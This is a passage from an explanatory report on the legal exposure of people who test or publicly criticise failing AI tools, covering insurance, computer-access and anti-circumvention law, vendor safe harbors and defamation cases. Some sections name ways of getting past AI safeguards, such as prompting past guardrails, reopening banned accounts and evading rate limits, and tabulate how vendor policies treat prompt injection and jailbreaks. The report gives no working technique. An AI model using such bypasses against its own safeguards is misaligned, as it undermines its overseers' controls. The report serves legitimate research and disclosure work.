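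Reports differ on how widely insurers have excluded AI. Jeziorski (2026), in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, described insurers rapidly adding sweeping exclusions at renewal. A month later, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported that most insurers' policies still did not address AI. Both accounts could be right if exclusions were rare to begin with and are now spreading. Policyholders can contest a refusal to pay because courts read exclusions narrowly, as United Policyholders' *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* argues. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, told Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

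Hospitals sometimes ask to be added to the vendor's insurance policy as an additional insured, but Fenwick's *Indemnifying AI Output* warns that this helps little if the policy excludes the relevant AI risk. The vendor would then have to pay under the indemnity from its own funds, which a small company may not have.

### Who covers the reporter

The hospital's protections may not extend to the doctor. An employer is more likely to pay for a defamation claim if the doctor spoke as part of the job, for instance by presenting the review at a conference with the hospital's approval. It is much less likely to pay if the doctor posted on a personal account after the hospital refused permission. Before speaking, the doctor should ask the hospital to state in writing whether it would pay. If the hospital does pay, it may want to choose the lawyer and decide when to settle, and its wish to stay on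 good terms with the vendor could affect both decisions.

A researcher should ask the university the same question. The university's cover may depend on whether the study is part of the researcher's duties, and it may not include students, visitors or unpaid collaborators. It may also exclude paid consulting for the hospital.

Journalists on staff can usually expect their employer to handle a claim. Freelancers need to read their contract, because it may require them to guarantee that an article defames no one and to indemnify the publisher if someone sues. A freelancer who earned $1,000 for a story about the sepsis tool could owe the publisher far more than that. Freelancers may want to ask the publisher to limit the guarantee to what they knew or should have known, and to add them to its media liability policy, which insures against claims such as defamation and invasion of privacy. If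 the policy doesn't cover them, they may need to buy their own.

The new AI exclusions could affect reporters even though insurers seem to have designed them for companies that build or use AI. General liability policies often cover libel and product disparagement as "personal and advertising injury", at least for organizations outside the media business. One of the ISO forms excludes any such injury "arising out of" generative AI. A typical case would be a company whose chatbot defames someone, but an insurer might try to apply the same words to a nonprofit sued by a vendor for criticizing the vendor's chatbot.

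Some wording would make that argument easier. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a real policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. A researcher who asks a chatbot a thousand medical questions has used generative AI, and so has a journalist who gets a chatbot to summarize court documents for an article about a different product. Haynes Boone says policyholders may be able to negotiate these terms, and a reporter could ask for an exception for testing, research and news coverage.

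A homeowner's or umbrella policy sometimes covers the patient's family for libel, but many families won't have that cover, and few will think to check before posting.

### When silence costs more

Saying nothing can also create liability. A hospital that knows its tool misses a third of cases and keeps using it unchanged may be negligent toward later patients, and a vendor that learns of a danger may have a duty to warn its customers.

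With the same figures, suppose the hospital has no insurance and the vendor's cap applies to all claims together. If the hospital stays silent, it pays $2.1 million on the first claim and risks a second claim of $2.5 million, with nothing left from the vendor. If it speaks, it prevents the second claim but is certain to forfeit the vendor's $400,000. Silence then costs more on average if the chance of the second claim is above 16 percent. If the chance of forfeiture is only one in four, the threshold falls to 4 percent. This calculation leaves out claims that publicity might attract from earlier patients, and one such claim would cancel the saving from one prevented claim.

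Insurance makes silence cheaper for the hospital, since the insurer would pay for most of the second claim too. More importantly, the hospital can avoid much of the later harm without telling the public, by changing the alert threshold, warning its own staff or switching the tool off. Its duty to its own patients gives it a strong reason to do one of these things, but a much weaker reason to tell other hospitals, whose patients are unlikely to sue it. The cost of later harm therefore gives the hospital more reason to act on the flaw than to make it public.

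Research on medical apologies gives some evidence on whether candor leads to larger claims. Many US states have apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice case. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Ho and Liu, who found that malpractice payments were 13 percent, or $32,342, lower in states with such laws. They used a national database of cases that ended in payment, so the result doesn't show whether fewer patients sued. States that passed apology laws may also have differed in other ways.

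Other evidence is less encouraging. *Defensive Medicine*, a review of how fear of lawsuits affects doctors, concluded that there was a lack of meaningful data on whether apology laws work. *On the Influence of Apologies on the Likelihood of Lawsuits* analyzed social media posts about perceived medical negligence and found that people who had received an apology were neither more nor less likely to show an intention to sue. The researchers inferred that intention from posts about the same case in legal forums, an imperfect measure.

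None of these studies is about AI, and a private apology differs from a public statement that a product failed. A patient who hears an apology already knows that something went wrong, whereas a published failure rate may alert people who did not know of any problem. Apology laws would probably not protect the published rate, since it is a factual finding rather than an expression of regret.

The hospital can be candid with the family without deciding who was at fault. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* explains that the UK's statutory duty requires an apology in the form of an "expression of sorrow or regret", which need not admit fault. A US hospital could similarly tell the family that it is sorry, that the tool gave no alert, and that it is still investigating whether an alert would have changed the outcome.

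## Testing the system without breaking access law

Before anyone will believe that an AI system is failing, a researcher usually has to test it, sometimes in ways the vendor forbids. This testing can create liability even if the suspicion is right, because truth is a defense to defamation but access law governs how the researcher got the evidence. The main federal access laws in the United States are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers bypassing technical locks. Private companies can sue under both, and prosecutors can bring charges.

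### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it an offense to obtain information from a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Someone who logs in with a stolen password has no authorization. Exceeding authorized access is harder to define, because it applies to people who were allowed in. Prosecutors and some courts once applied it to anyone who used a computer for a purpose its owner had forbidden. On that reading, a researcher who tested a chatbot in breach of its terms of service might have committed a federal crime.

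The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database. His department let him use the database, but only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. It reasoned that the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or databases, but not people who have an improper motive for looking at information they are entitled to see. The Court compared this test to asking whether a gate is up or down.

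A chatbot account gives a researcher access to the chatbot, so asking it a thousand medical questions probably does not violate the Act, even if the terms ban that kind of research. Reading other customers' conversations probably would. But the Court left open, in a footnote, whether only technical barriers limit access or whether a contract or policy can too, so a vendor could still argue that its terms put part of the service off-limits.

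A researcher faces more legal risk once the vendor has told them to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company had violated the Act by continuing to collect data from Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. The court also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the Act. A researcher who opens a second account after a suspension therefore takes a greater risk than one who only broke a rule on the first account. The decision is older than *Van Buren*, but a vendor's lawyers would probably still cite it.

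Under a Justice Department policy in place since 2022, federal prosecutors "should decline prosecution" if the conduct was good-faith security research, as disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) recounts. Disclose.io is a project that promotes legal protection for people who report security flaws. The policy makes a federal prosecution of an honest researcher unlikely, but it expressly creates no enforceable right, so a researcher who was charged anyway could not use it to get the case dismissed. The department can also change the policy, and state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws, do not have to follow it.

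The policy also does not stop a vendor from suing. A company can bring a civil claim under the Act if it suffered damage or loss, and in most cases it must show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The cost of investigating the access can count towards that amount, so 34 hours spent tracing what the researcher did would be enough if the vendor's engineers cost $150 an hour. The vendor would still have to prove that the access was unauthorized, but the researcher would have to pay a lawyer to dispute it.

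Much AI testing may also fall outside the policy because it isn't security research. Geiger and Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy after a copyright ruling in October 2024, noted that researchers also test AI for inaccuracy, discrimination and toxic output. A sepsis tool that is secure against hackers may still endanger patients if it misses a third of cases. Geiger and Chopra reported that the Justice Department was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws, but the policy still concerned security research when disclose.io described it in August 2026.

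State AI laws have not filled the gap. Disclose.io reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI, four of which had become law, and found that none made researchers liable. Several have good-faith clauses, but these protect only developers' statements or employees who blow the whistle, not independent testing.

### Section 1201 and its exemptions

Someone who breaks a program's encryption to see how it works can violate section 1201, the ban on bypassing technical locks, even if they distribute no copies. A successful plaintiff can choose damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of proving its losses.

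Congress included some permanent exemptions to the ban on circumventing access controls, for example for encryption research. The Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones every three years on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Under the test in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), people who want an exemption must show that the ban harms their ability to make lawful use of a class of works, or is likely to within three years. The Office also weighs the effect on research, criticism and news reporting against the effect on the market for the works. A temporary exemption covers only the act of circumvention, because the Librarian cannot exempt people who supply others with tools for it.

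One of the temporary exemptions covers good-faith security research. It applies if the researcher lawfully acquired the device that runs the program, or if the owner or operator of the computer gave permission. A researcher testing software on their own laptop may therefore not need the vendor's permission. But a hosted chatbot runs on computers that the vendor or its cloud provider operates, so the researcher would still need permission. The exemption is also not a defense under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

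In the rulemaking that ended in October 2024, AI researchers asked for a separate exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, the term used in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote in favor of protecting AI research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Register, also supported an exemption. The Register still recommended against it, and the Librarian denied it.

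The reason for the refusal partly helped the researchers. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the Register found their difficulties "arise from third-party control of online platforms rather than the operation of" section 1201. A vendor that closes a researcher's account is using its control over its own service, and an exemption from section 1201 would not stop it. The refusal was not a judgment that the research lacked value. Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, explained that the telecommunications agency tends to consider policy, while the Copyright Office considers what the statute authorizes it to do.

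The Office also took the view that several common practices do not, on their own, violate section 1201. Geiger and Chopra list three: using prompts to get past a model's guardrails, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. They work with the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for this clarification and had an interest in presenting it as a success, but they acknowledge that it is not an exemption. Courts can disagree with the Office, although a researcher facing a section 1201 claim could cite its reasoning. Breaking encryption to study a model's accuracy or bias remains risky because the existing exemption covers only security. The Office interpreted only section 1201, so opening a new account after a ban could still lead to a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or for breach of contract.

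The next rulemaking is under way. According to the notice of October 28, 2026, summarized in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office received 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The security-research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030. Blaze and Bellovin were among those who asked for its renewal, in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*. Renewal won't extend the exemption to research on accuracy or bias, because petitioners cannot use the renewal process to add new activities.

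Anyone who wanted a new exemption for AI research had to petition separately by August 24, 2026. The Office has grouped the new proposals, with the disputed medical exemption, into ten classes. Its summary names only the class on repairing computer programs, so researchers will need to check the list in the notice to see whether another class covers AI research. Supporters of any proposed exemption must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. If none of the ten classes covers AI research, the next regular chance to propose one will probably come in 2029.

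### What a vendor's promise has to cover

A vendor can remove much of the legal risk by promising not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. This promise, called a safe harbor, often appears in the vendor's policy on reporting security flaws. How much it protects a researcher depends on its wording.

The vendor should specify which products and which kinds of flaw its promise covers. A safe harbor for "security vulnerabilities" might protect someone who finds a way to read other customers' data, but not someone who finds that a chatbot recommends dangerous drug doses. The vendor also needs to prohibit some tests, such as those that expose patients' records or disrupt the service for everyone else.

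It should also state that testing within the rules is authorized. This is stronger than a promise not to sue, because a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on a lack of authorization. With the vendor's permission on record, a prosecutor would also find it hard to prove the offense. The vendor should extend the permission to section 1201 if the research involves getting past technical locks.

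A vendor that authorizes a researcher to access its system for testing could still sue for breach of contract if its terms of service ban that testing. The safe harbor should therefore waive contract claims over permitted testing, or state that it takes priority over any conflicting terms.

A vendor could keep all of these promises and still close a researcher's account, so the safe harbor should also rule out suspension for permitted testing. Even then, automated filters may suspend an account before any employee learns that the testing was permitted. A useful program would let researchers register their accounts in advance and restore access quickly after a mistaken suspension.

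A safe harbor that ends after any breach of the rules gives researchers little reassurance, because they can break a rule by mistake. A disclosure guide from five agencies has a model clause that requires only a "good-faith effort to comply", according to disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Under such a clause, a researcher who accidentally saw another customer's data, stopped and reported it should keep the protection.

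Even a well-written safe harbor binds only the company that made it. A chatbot vendor can't authorize tests of a hospital's computers, nor can the hospital waive the vendor's rights. Vendors can also change or suspend their programs. A September issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused external safety testing. A researcher should save a dated copy of the policy before starting and check for changes during a long project.

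HackerOne, a company that runs programs in which businesses pay outsiders for finding security flaws, introduced a framework for AI research in January 2026. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, described it as voluntary and meant to give legal clarity to outside researchers, including those who study safety and "unexpected" behavior. That scope is broader than security and could help someone studying harmful advice. But because the framework is voluntary, the researcher has to check whether the vendor has adopted it and whether the wording covers contract claims and suspension.

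### What vendors' policies cover

Many vendors have no policy for a researcher to rely on. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) studied 264 AI companies from product lists published by Gartner, a market research company. Of these, 96 (36 percent) had no public channel for reporting a security flaw, and only 48 had policies that specifically mentioned AI flaws.

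Piao and colleagues sorted the companies by their approach to AI flaws. They classed 46 as proactive because those companies gave researchers some guidance on reporting such flaws. Another 115 were silent, meaning they accepted security reports without addressing AI. The remaining 103 were restrictive, mostly because they had no reporting channel, though some explicitly refused AI reports. Companies that sell models were more likely than others to mention AI flaws.

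Safe harbor clauses appeared in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 percent of those that did not. In total, roughly 54 companies, or about one in five of the whole sample, had one. Such a clause doesn't necessarily waive contract claims or protect a researcher's account.

The policies also differed on which AI problems they accepted:

| Type of problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
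|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that a model follows) | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination (false output presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Companies are therefore fairly likely to welcome a report of a data leak, but often not a report of false medical advice. Policies were split almost evenly on whether harmful content was in scope. Most did not mention wrong answers, and those that did almost always put them out of scope. The counts are small, and the companies revised their policies often, so some may have changed since the study's data ended in August 2025. The sample consists of companies that provide models, generative AI applications or tools for building AI, and it may not represent vendors of hospital software.

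The companies gave understandable reasons for these exclusions. Eight said a problem had to have a demonstrable impact, and seven said some reported attacks were just the model's expected behavior. Five excluded problems that researchers could not reproduce, though reproducing a problem is difficult when a system gives varying answers. Google noted that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. A company that paid a bounty for every false answer would also receive far more reports than it could handle.

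But what these programs accept does not match what goes wrong in public. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents involving 47 of the vendors. They found that most incidents concerned unsafe content, while vendors and academic researchers concentrated on technical vulnerabilities.

Vendors mean different things by "out of scope." Some won't pay for a report about harmful output but will accept it through another channel. Others may withdraw the safe harbor as well as the reward. Before testing, a researcher should ask the vendor in writing whether its safe harbor covers problems it doesn't pay for.

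### Choosing a way to test

Suppose the university researcher wants to know whether a public chatbot gives dangerous advice about sepsis. With an ordinary account, the researcher can ask it questions and record the answers. After *Van Buren*, that probably does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the Copyright Office's reasoning makes a section 1201 claim unlikely to succeed. The more realistic risks are a contract claim and suspension of the account. If the vendor suspends the account, appealing is safer than opening another one under a different name. The researcher can also publish the results already collected, if the contract permits, and say that the vendor ended the test early.

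A vendor's research program is a better choice for testing that the ordinary terms forbid, such as deliberately bypassing safeguards. It may also bring higher usage limits or contact with engineers who can identify the model version. But joining the program does not necessarily make every test lawful. A program that covers prompt injection and data leaks may not protect a study of false medical advice. A program's rules may also restrict when the researcher can publish, so they need the same careful reading as a contract.

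Neither option is likely to help with the hospital's sepsis tool, because the vendor does not sell accounts to the public and may have no research program. The hospital's records are the safest source. If the hospital gives the researcher a file of past cases, with the time of each alert and each diagnosis, the researcher can check whether the tool caught 67 of 100 sepsis cases without accessing the vendor's computers or unlocking its software. The hospital controls the records and can authorize access to them, subject to privacy law and any ethics approval the study needs.

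The researcher should still use only the files that the hospital has made available. Using the sepsis data for an unapproved second study would probably not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the researcher was entitled to see the data, much as Van Buren was entitled to use the police database. It could, however, breach the data agreement and privacy rules. Opening a restricted folder of other patients' records would be more serious, because the researcher was not entitled to access that folder at all.

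Past records may not explain why the tool missed the other 33 cases, so the researcher might want to test it with invented patients. The hospital can authorize this on its own computers if its contract with the vendor allows it, but if the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the researcher may also need the vendor's permission. Borrowing the doctor's login would not give the researcher permission, because the hospital gave that access to the doctor. Breaking a technical lock to read the tool's code would risk violating section 1201, and the security-research exemption probably would not apply to a study of missed diagnoses.

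It is usually easier to ask the hospital which alert threshold it chose and which software version it ran, and then ask the vendor how it counted cases for its 90 percent figure. If the vendor refuses to answer, the researcher can still report the count from the hospital's records and say the cause is unknown.

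## Wording an allegation that can be defended

When someone reports the researcher's count from the hospital's records, the wording largely determines what the vendor can sue over. "The vendor lied" and "the tool missed 33 of the 100 confirmed cases we reviewed" might come from the same spreadsheet, but they need different evidence. In the United States, state law mostly governs defamation, within limits set by the First Amendment. The details vary between states, but the main elements are similar.

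### What a vendor has to prove

A vendor that sues for defamation must identify a statement of fact, meaning one that evidence could prove true or false. "This software misses a third of sepsis cases" is a statement of fact, while "this software is horrible" probably isn't. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies a false fact, so "in my opinion, the vendor lied" is little safer than "the vendor lied". Context matters too, because readers are more likely to take a claim as fact in a hospital's review than in an angry post, where they expect exaggeration.

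The statement must also be false, and a small mistake is not enough. Under New York law, which the Delaware Superior Court applied in a 2023 ruling against Fox News, courts ask whether the truth would have had a different effect on the average reader. If the tool missed 33 cases and the doctor wrote 34, the truth would not have had a different effect, but if the doctor wrote 53, it probably would have. When the subject is of public concern, as the safety of a medical tool almost certainly is, the vendor generally has to prove that the statement is false. Even so, a reporter who can prove it true will find the case much easier to defend.

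Publication means telling anyone other than the vendor. An email to one other hospital is enough, but a private complaint to the vendor is not. A person who repeats someone else's accusation publishes it again and can be liable for it.

The statement has to be about the company that sues. Leaving out the vendor's name may not help if readers can work it out, for instance from a press release in which the hospital announced the purchase.

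The vendor also has to show damage, but courts sometimes presume it. New York treats an accusation of a serious crime, or one that harms a business, as defamation "per se". Fortune (2023) reported that Dominion Voting Systems, the company suing Fox, therefore did not have to prove damages to establish liability. But the Supreme Court has ruled that if the subject is of public concern and the vendor proves only carelessness, it has to show an actual loss.

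### How careful the reporter has to be

The remaining element is fault. If the vendor is a private figure, most states require only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A doctor who calls the advertised 90 percent false without asking how the vendor calculated it may be negligent, because a careful doctor would probably have asked.

Public figures have to prove actual malice, which depends on what the speaker believed. A doctor who never thought to ask has not acted with actual malice, but one who avoided asking because they suspected the answer would undermine the accusation might have. If the speaker is an organization, the vendor has to show that the people responsible for the statement had this state of mind.

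A ruling from October 2026 shows how much this standard can protect. *Lawsuit against Ex-Overstock CEO tied to 2020 election film falls apart* (Johnson, 2026) describes a suit by Eric Coomer, a former Dominion executive, against the businessman Patrick Byrne. In a film Byrne produced, a man said he had heard Coomer say on a conference call that he had "made sure" Donald Trump would lose the 2020 election. Coomer denied being on any such call. Judge Tom Barber ruled for Byrne because Coomer could not show by clear and convincing evidence that Byrne doubted the story. It did not matter whether a reasonable person would have investigated first. Barber wrote that this policy "might deserve reexamination" by higher courts.

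It is hard to predict whether a court will treat an AI company as a public figure. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the Supreme Court said public figures are mainly people with general fame or people who have thrown themselves into a particular public controversy. Courts apply these categories to companies case by case, considering factors such as their prominence and how they have sought publicity. OpenAI would probably qualify in a dispute about ChatGPT's safety. A startup known only to hospital buyers might not, and a critic can't turn it into a public figure just by criticizing it.

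Some states protect speakers more than the Constitution requires. Colorado law, which applied in Coomer's case, requires proof of actual malice whenever the statement involves a matter of public concern. But a reporter often can't know in advance which state's law will apply, so it is safer to check an allegation as if negligence were enough for liability.

### Opinions and official records

The law protects an opinion if the speaker states the facts behind it and those facts are true. Readers can then judge the conclusion for themselves. They can do that with "This tool isn't good enough for our patients, because it missed 33 of the 100 confirmed cases we reviewed", but not with "If you knew what I know, you'd switch it off", which hints at damaging facts that nobody can check.

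The fair report privilege protects an accurate account of a court case or other official proceeding, even if someone in the proceeding said something false. If the patient's family sues and alleges that the tool's failure killed their relative, a journalist can report that allegation without proving it, as long as the journalist attributes it to the lawsuit. The privilege doesn't apply if the family makes the allegation only in an interview.

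Words such as "alleged" can also help if the rest of the article presents the claim as unproven. Courts have protected articles that made clear investigators were still trying to establish what had happened. But "allegedly" helps little if the next sentence assumes guilt.

### Criticism of the product

Trade libel, which covers false statements about a product, is harder to prove than defamation, so a vendor may prefer to sue for defamation. The vendor can also bring both claims over the same words. For example, someone who writes "The vendor knowingly sells a tool that doesn't work" is both criticizing the product and accusing the company of dishonesty.

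The best-known product case is *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union* (1984). A magazine wrote in a review that the sound of instruments played through a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". The trial judge found that the sound actually moved along the wall between the speakers, and that the difference mattered. Bose still lost in the Supreme Court because the inaccurate wording did not show actual malice.

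Companies sometimes sue scientists as well. Law360's *Defamation Litigation Roundup* reports that a judge spared researchers from a suit by a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary over their talc research.

A reporter who works for a competing vendor faces an extra risk, because federal law lets companies sue rivals over false advertising. IP Update's *False Advertising* (2023) describes an appeals court allowing such a claim over how the security company Malwarebytes had described another security company's software. A hospital or university that isn't selling a rival product is much less exposed to this claim.

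### ShotSpotter's suit against VICE

ShotSpotter uses networks of microphones to detect gunfire and alert the police. Its software filters out noises such as fireworks, and human reviewers listen to what remains. In July 2021 VICE published an article headlined "Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence from Gunshot-Detecting AI", which relied mainly on filings from three court cases. ShotSpotter sued that October, arguing that VICE had falsely accused it of conspiring with police to frame Black men.

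The company challenged 15 statements, of which 11 were in the article, three in tweets by the editor Jason Koebler and one in a podcast. It sought about $300.1 million, made up of $50 million in general damages, $50 million for lost future profits, $100 million for lost enterprise value, $100 million in punitive damages and $100,000 for the cost of fighting what it called disinformation.

In Delaware Superior Court's *ShotSpotter Inc. v. VICE Media, LLC* (2022), Judge Sheldon Rennie dismissed the whole case before trial. He sorted the statements into groups and rejected each group for a different reason:

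| Statements | What VICE or its staff claimed | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|---|
| Four about altered data | Police ask ShotSpotter to alter evidence, and there is "a pattern of alterations" | Fair report of court proceedings |
| Three tweets | Police ask the company to "fabricate gunshots from thin air"; "Blatant corruption" | Opinion, with the supporting evidence linked |
| Eight about particular cases and untested evidence | Prosecutors withdrew evidence, an analyst moved an alert's location, and a recording disappeared | Substantially true, or opinion based on facts in the article |

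Much of VICE's defense came from the testimony of ShotSpotter's own engineer, Paul Greene. He testified in one criminal case that, on a customer's instructions, employees changed the system's classification of a sound, and that this "happens all the time". VICE could therefore report a pattern of alterations without proving that any of them was improper.

The tweets were much harsher than the article. Rennie treated "blatant corruption" as rhetoric. He held that the claims about inventing gunshots were protected because Koebler had linked to the article or attached excerpts from it and from the testimony, so readers could judge Koebler's interpretation for themselves. The same claims would have been much harder to defend without those links and excerpts.

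ShotSpotter did not dispute that it was a public figure, so it also needed evidence of actual malice. It argued that VICE had picked facts to suit a predetermined story, had wanted the traffic and had refused to retract. Rennie answered that "sloppy reporting does not establish recklessness" and that VICE had no duty to publish flattering facts. VICE had also asked ShotSpotter for comment before publication and reported the company's reply that courts had admitted its evidence in 190 cases.

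VICE later corrected the article. SoundThinking, as ShotSpotter is now called, quotes the editor's note. VICE had reported that in the murder case against Michael Williams, the first alert placed the gunfire a mile from the alleged murder scene and an analyst changed the coordinates months later. According to the note, court documents that VICE received after publication showed that ShotSpotter had identified the same intersection both times. The note also clarified that although the original recording in another case no longer existed, the jury had heard a redacted copy.

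The judge had accepted the statement about Williams as substantially true, partly because VICE took it from a motion by Williams's lawyer and the complaint acknowledged some change of location. The law therefore protected VICE even though VICE had to correct a serious accusation. SoundThinking's claim that VICE retracted its core allegations seems too strong, since the note does not withdraw the testimony about changed classifications. But the company had a real grievance, and it got a correction without winning damages in court.

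### A fever detector and an online review

In March 2020 X.Labs launched Feevr, an "AI-based" system that used a thermal camera attached to a phone to pick out people with a raised temperature. IPVM, a website that reviews surveillance equipment, warned that false positives and negatives were "highly likely". It pointed out that the camera's manufacturer specified an accuracy of only plus or minus 3°C, while most competing systems claimed 0.3°C or better. A second article, "Beware of Feevr", said the product "fundamentally lacks accuracy for its use".

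X.Labs sued that May for defamation, trade libel and seven other claims. IPVM had tested the camera but not the complete product, and X.Labs alleged that the website had twice declined its offer of a unit to test. X.Labs argued that Feevr used its own AI software, so the camera's specifications did not establish the whole system's accuracy.

In *Royal Holdings Technologies Corp. v. IPVM* (2020), IPVM argued that its criticism was accurate or was opinion based on disclosed facts. The judge, in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, disagreed about the statements on accuracy because IPVM presented itself as an expert giving objective analysis, and product testing could show whether Feevr was accurate. The judge relied on an earlier appeals court decision about the television commentator Andy Rooney, who had tried a windshield treatment called Rain-X and said, "It didn't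 work." The appeals court treated that as a statement of fact, but Rooney still won because the manufacturer could not show that he was wrong.

IPVM won for a similar reason. On November 9, 2022, a federal appeals court reversed the decision because X.Labs had not adequately alleged that anything in the reviews was false, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Ninth Circuit rules in favor of tech review website in defamation suit*. The committee's lawyers represented IPVM, so they had a stake in the result. The appeal came under California's anti-SLAPP law. The ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

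A reviewer who says that an AI product is inaccurate should therefore expect a court to treat this as a statement of fact. The vendor then has to explain why the statement is wrong, which is difficult if the reviewer relied on the vendor's own specifications. IPVM would still have been safer if it had tested the complete product.

### A security finding blamed on AI

MeetingTV, a videoconferencing company, is suing over an error that it blames on security researchers' use of AI. On December 30, 2025, the security firm Koi published a report on a Chinese hacking operation and included a MeetingTV domain in its list of warning signs. Security vendors then blocked MeetingTV's services. On February 12, 2026, Koi removed the domain from the report and said it had found no evidence of a connection. MeetingTV sued in March, and its chief executive told Axios that many of the blocks remained (*Lawsuit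 accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings*).

MeetingTV argues that Koi relied on a nonexistent browser extension to link two hacking campaigns, and that Koi's AI system, Wings, invented the extension. TechRadar's *The false attributions were the direct product of Koi's unsupervised reliance* reports that MeetingTV also accuses Koi of publishing without contacting MeetingTV first. Axios found no direct evidence in the court filings that AI had produced the disputed findings. MeetingTV infers that it did from discrepancies in the report, but a human could have made the same mistake. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, lists the matter as *Incident 1587* (2026) and uses the word "alleged".

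Koi argues that security research is protected speech and that it never accused MeetingTV of being the hacker. It also says that vendors may have blocked MeetingTV for other reasons, including earlier complaints and research by another firm. Palo Alto Networks, which bought Koi in April and became a defendant in May, described the report as "safety research, not competitive mudslinging", according to Calcalist's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error*. The defendants have asked the court to dismiss the case. Their request was apparently still pending in July, when Asokan (2026) wrote *Palo Alto-Owned KOI Security Accused Of Publishing AI Hallucinated Findings*, and there appears to have been no ruling since.

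Asokan notes that MeetingTV named two of Koi's researchers as defendants, along with the company. If a researcher lets an AI model sort the hospital's 100 cases and publishes the total unchecked, the vendor could argue this was negligent, because such models are known to make things up. Actual malice would be harder to prove if the researcher honestly trusted the result. Checking all 100 charts by hand would remove most of the negligence argument.

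### Dominion's suits over election claims

The strongest recent examples of liability also involve claims that a technology had failed. After the 2020 US presidential election, Fox News broadcast claims that Dominion's voting machines had altered the results. Dominion sued for $1.6 billion. In March 2023, Judge Eric Davis of the Delaware Superior Court ruled before trial that the challenged statements were false.

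Dominion had unusually good evidence. A hand count in Maricopa County, Arizona, had matched the machine count exactly, and audits elsewhere found no sign of systematic fraud. Dominion gave its source code to experts on both sides. Its own expert found no mechanism for switching votes, and none of Fox's experts contested this. Most AI vendors would find it harder to prove a critic wrong, since whether the critic is right may depend on the threshold, the patients and the definition of a case.

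Fox argued that it had only reported newsworthy accusations by the president and his lawyers. Davis held that the question was whether the accusations were true, not whether Fox had repeated them accurately. He also ruled out Fox's defenses of neutral reporting and opinion, as Axios reported in *Dominion gets ruling to take Fox News to trial* (2023). A journalist who quotes the hospital doctor saying "the vendor lied" should therefore check the accusation, because quoting it does not make it safe to publish.

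Davis left the question of actual malice to a jury. In an earlier ruling, the court had found Dominion's allegations sufficient for the case to continue. Dominion alleged that Fox had contrary evidence from the Justice Department, election experts and Dominion itself, and that some of Fox's own reporters had called the claims false. Fox settled in April 2023 for $787.5 million.

The television network Newsmax also settled after a judge found its statements about Dominion false and defamatory. JURIST's *Newsmax settles $67 million defamation lawsuit over false 2020 US election claims* (2025) notes that malice and damages were still undecided. The two settlements total $854.5 million, but the amounts the networks agreed to pay to end the cases don't show what a jury would have awarded.

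Dominion's $1.3 billion suit against Mike Lindell, the chief executive of MyPillow, ended in June 2026. Gilmour's *Mike Lindell Reaches Settlement With Dominion Voting Systems* (2026) reports that the settlement was confidential. ABC News' *Voting machine company drops $1B defamation suit against Mike Lindell* (2026) adds that each side agreed to pay its own legal costs. In a separate case in 2025, a jury had ordered Lindell to pay $2.3 million to Coomer, a former Dominion director. Coomer later lost to Byrne, and his win against Lindell did not help him prove what Byrne had believed.

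### Four wordings for the hospital's finding

The doctor could describe the hospital's finding in several ways:

| Wording | What it asserts | What the doctor should be able to prove |
|---|---|---|
| "The vendor lied to hospitals about its tool." | The vendor made a false claim and knew it was false | The claim was false by the vendor's own definition, and the vendor knew |
| "The tool doesn't catch 90 percent of sepsis cases." | The advertised rate is wrong | The tool's real catch rate, counted in a way comparable to the vendor's |
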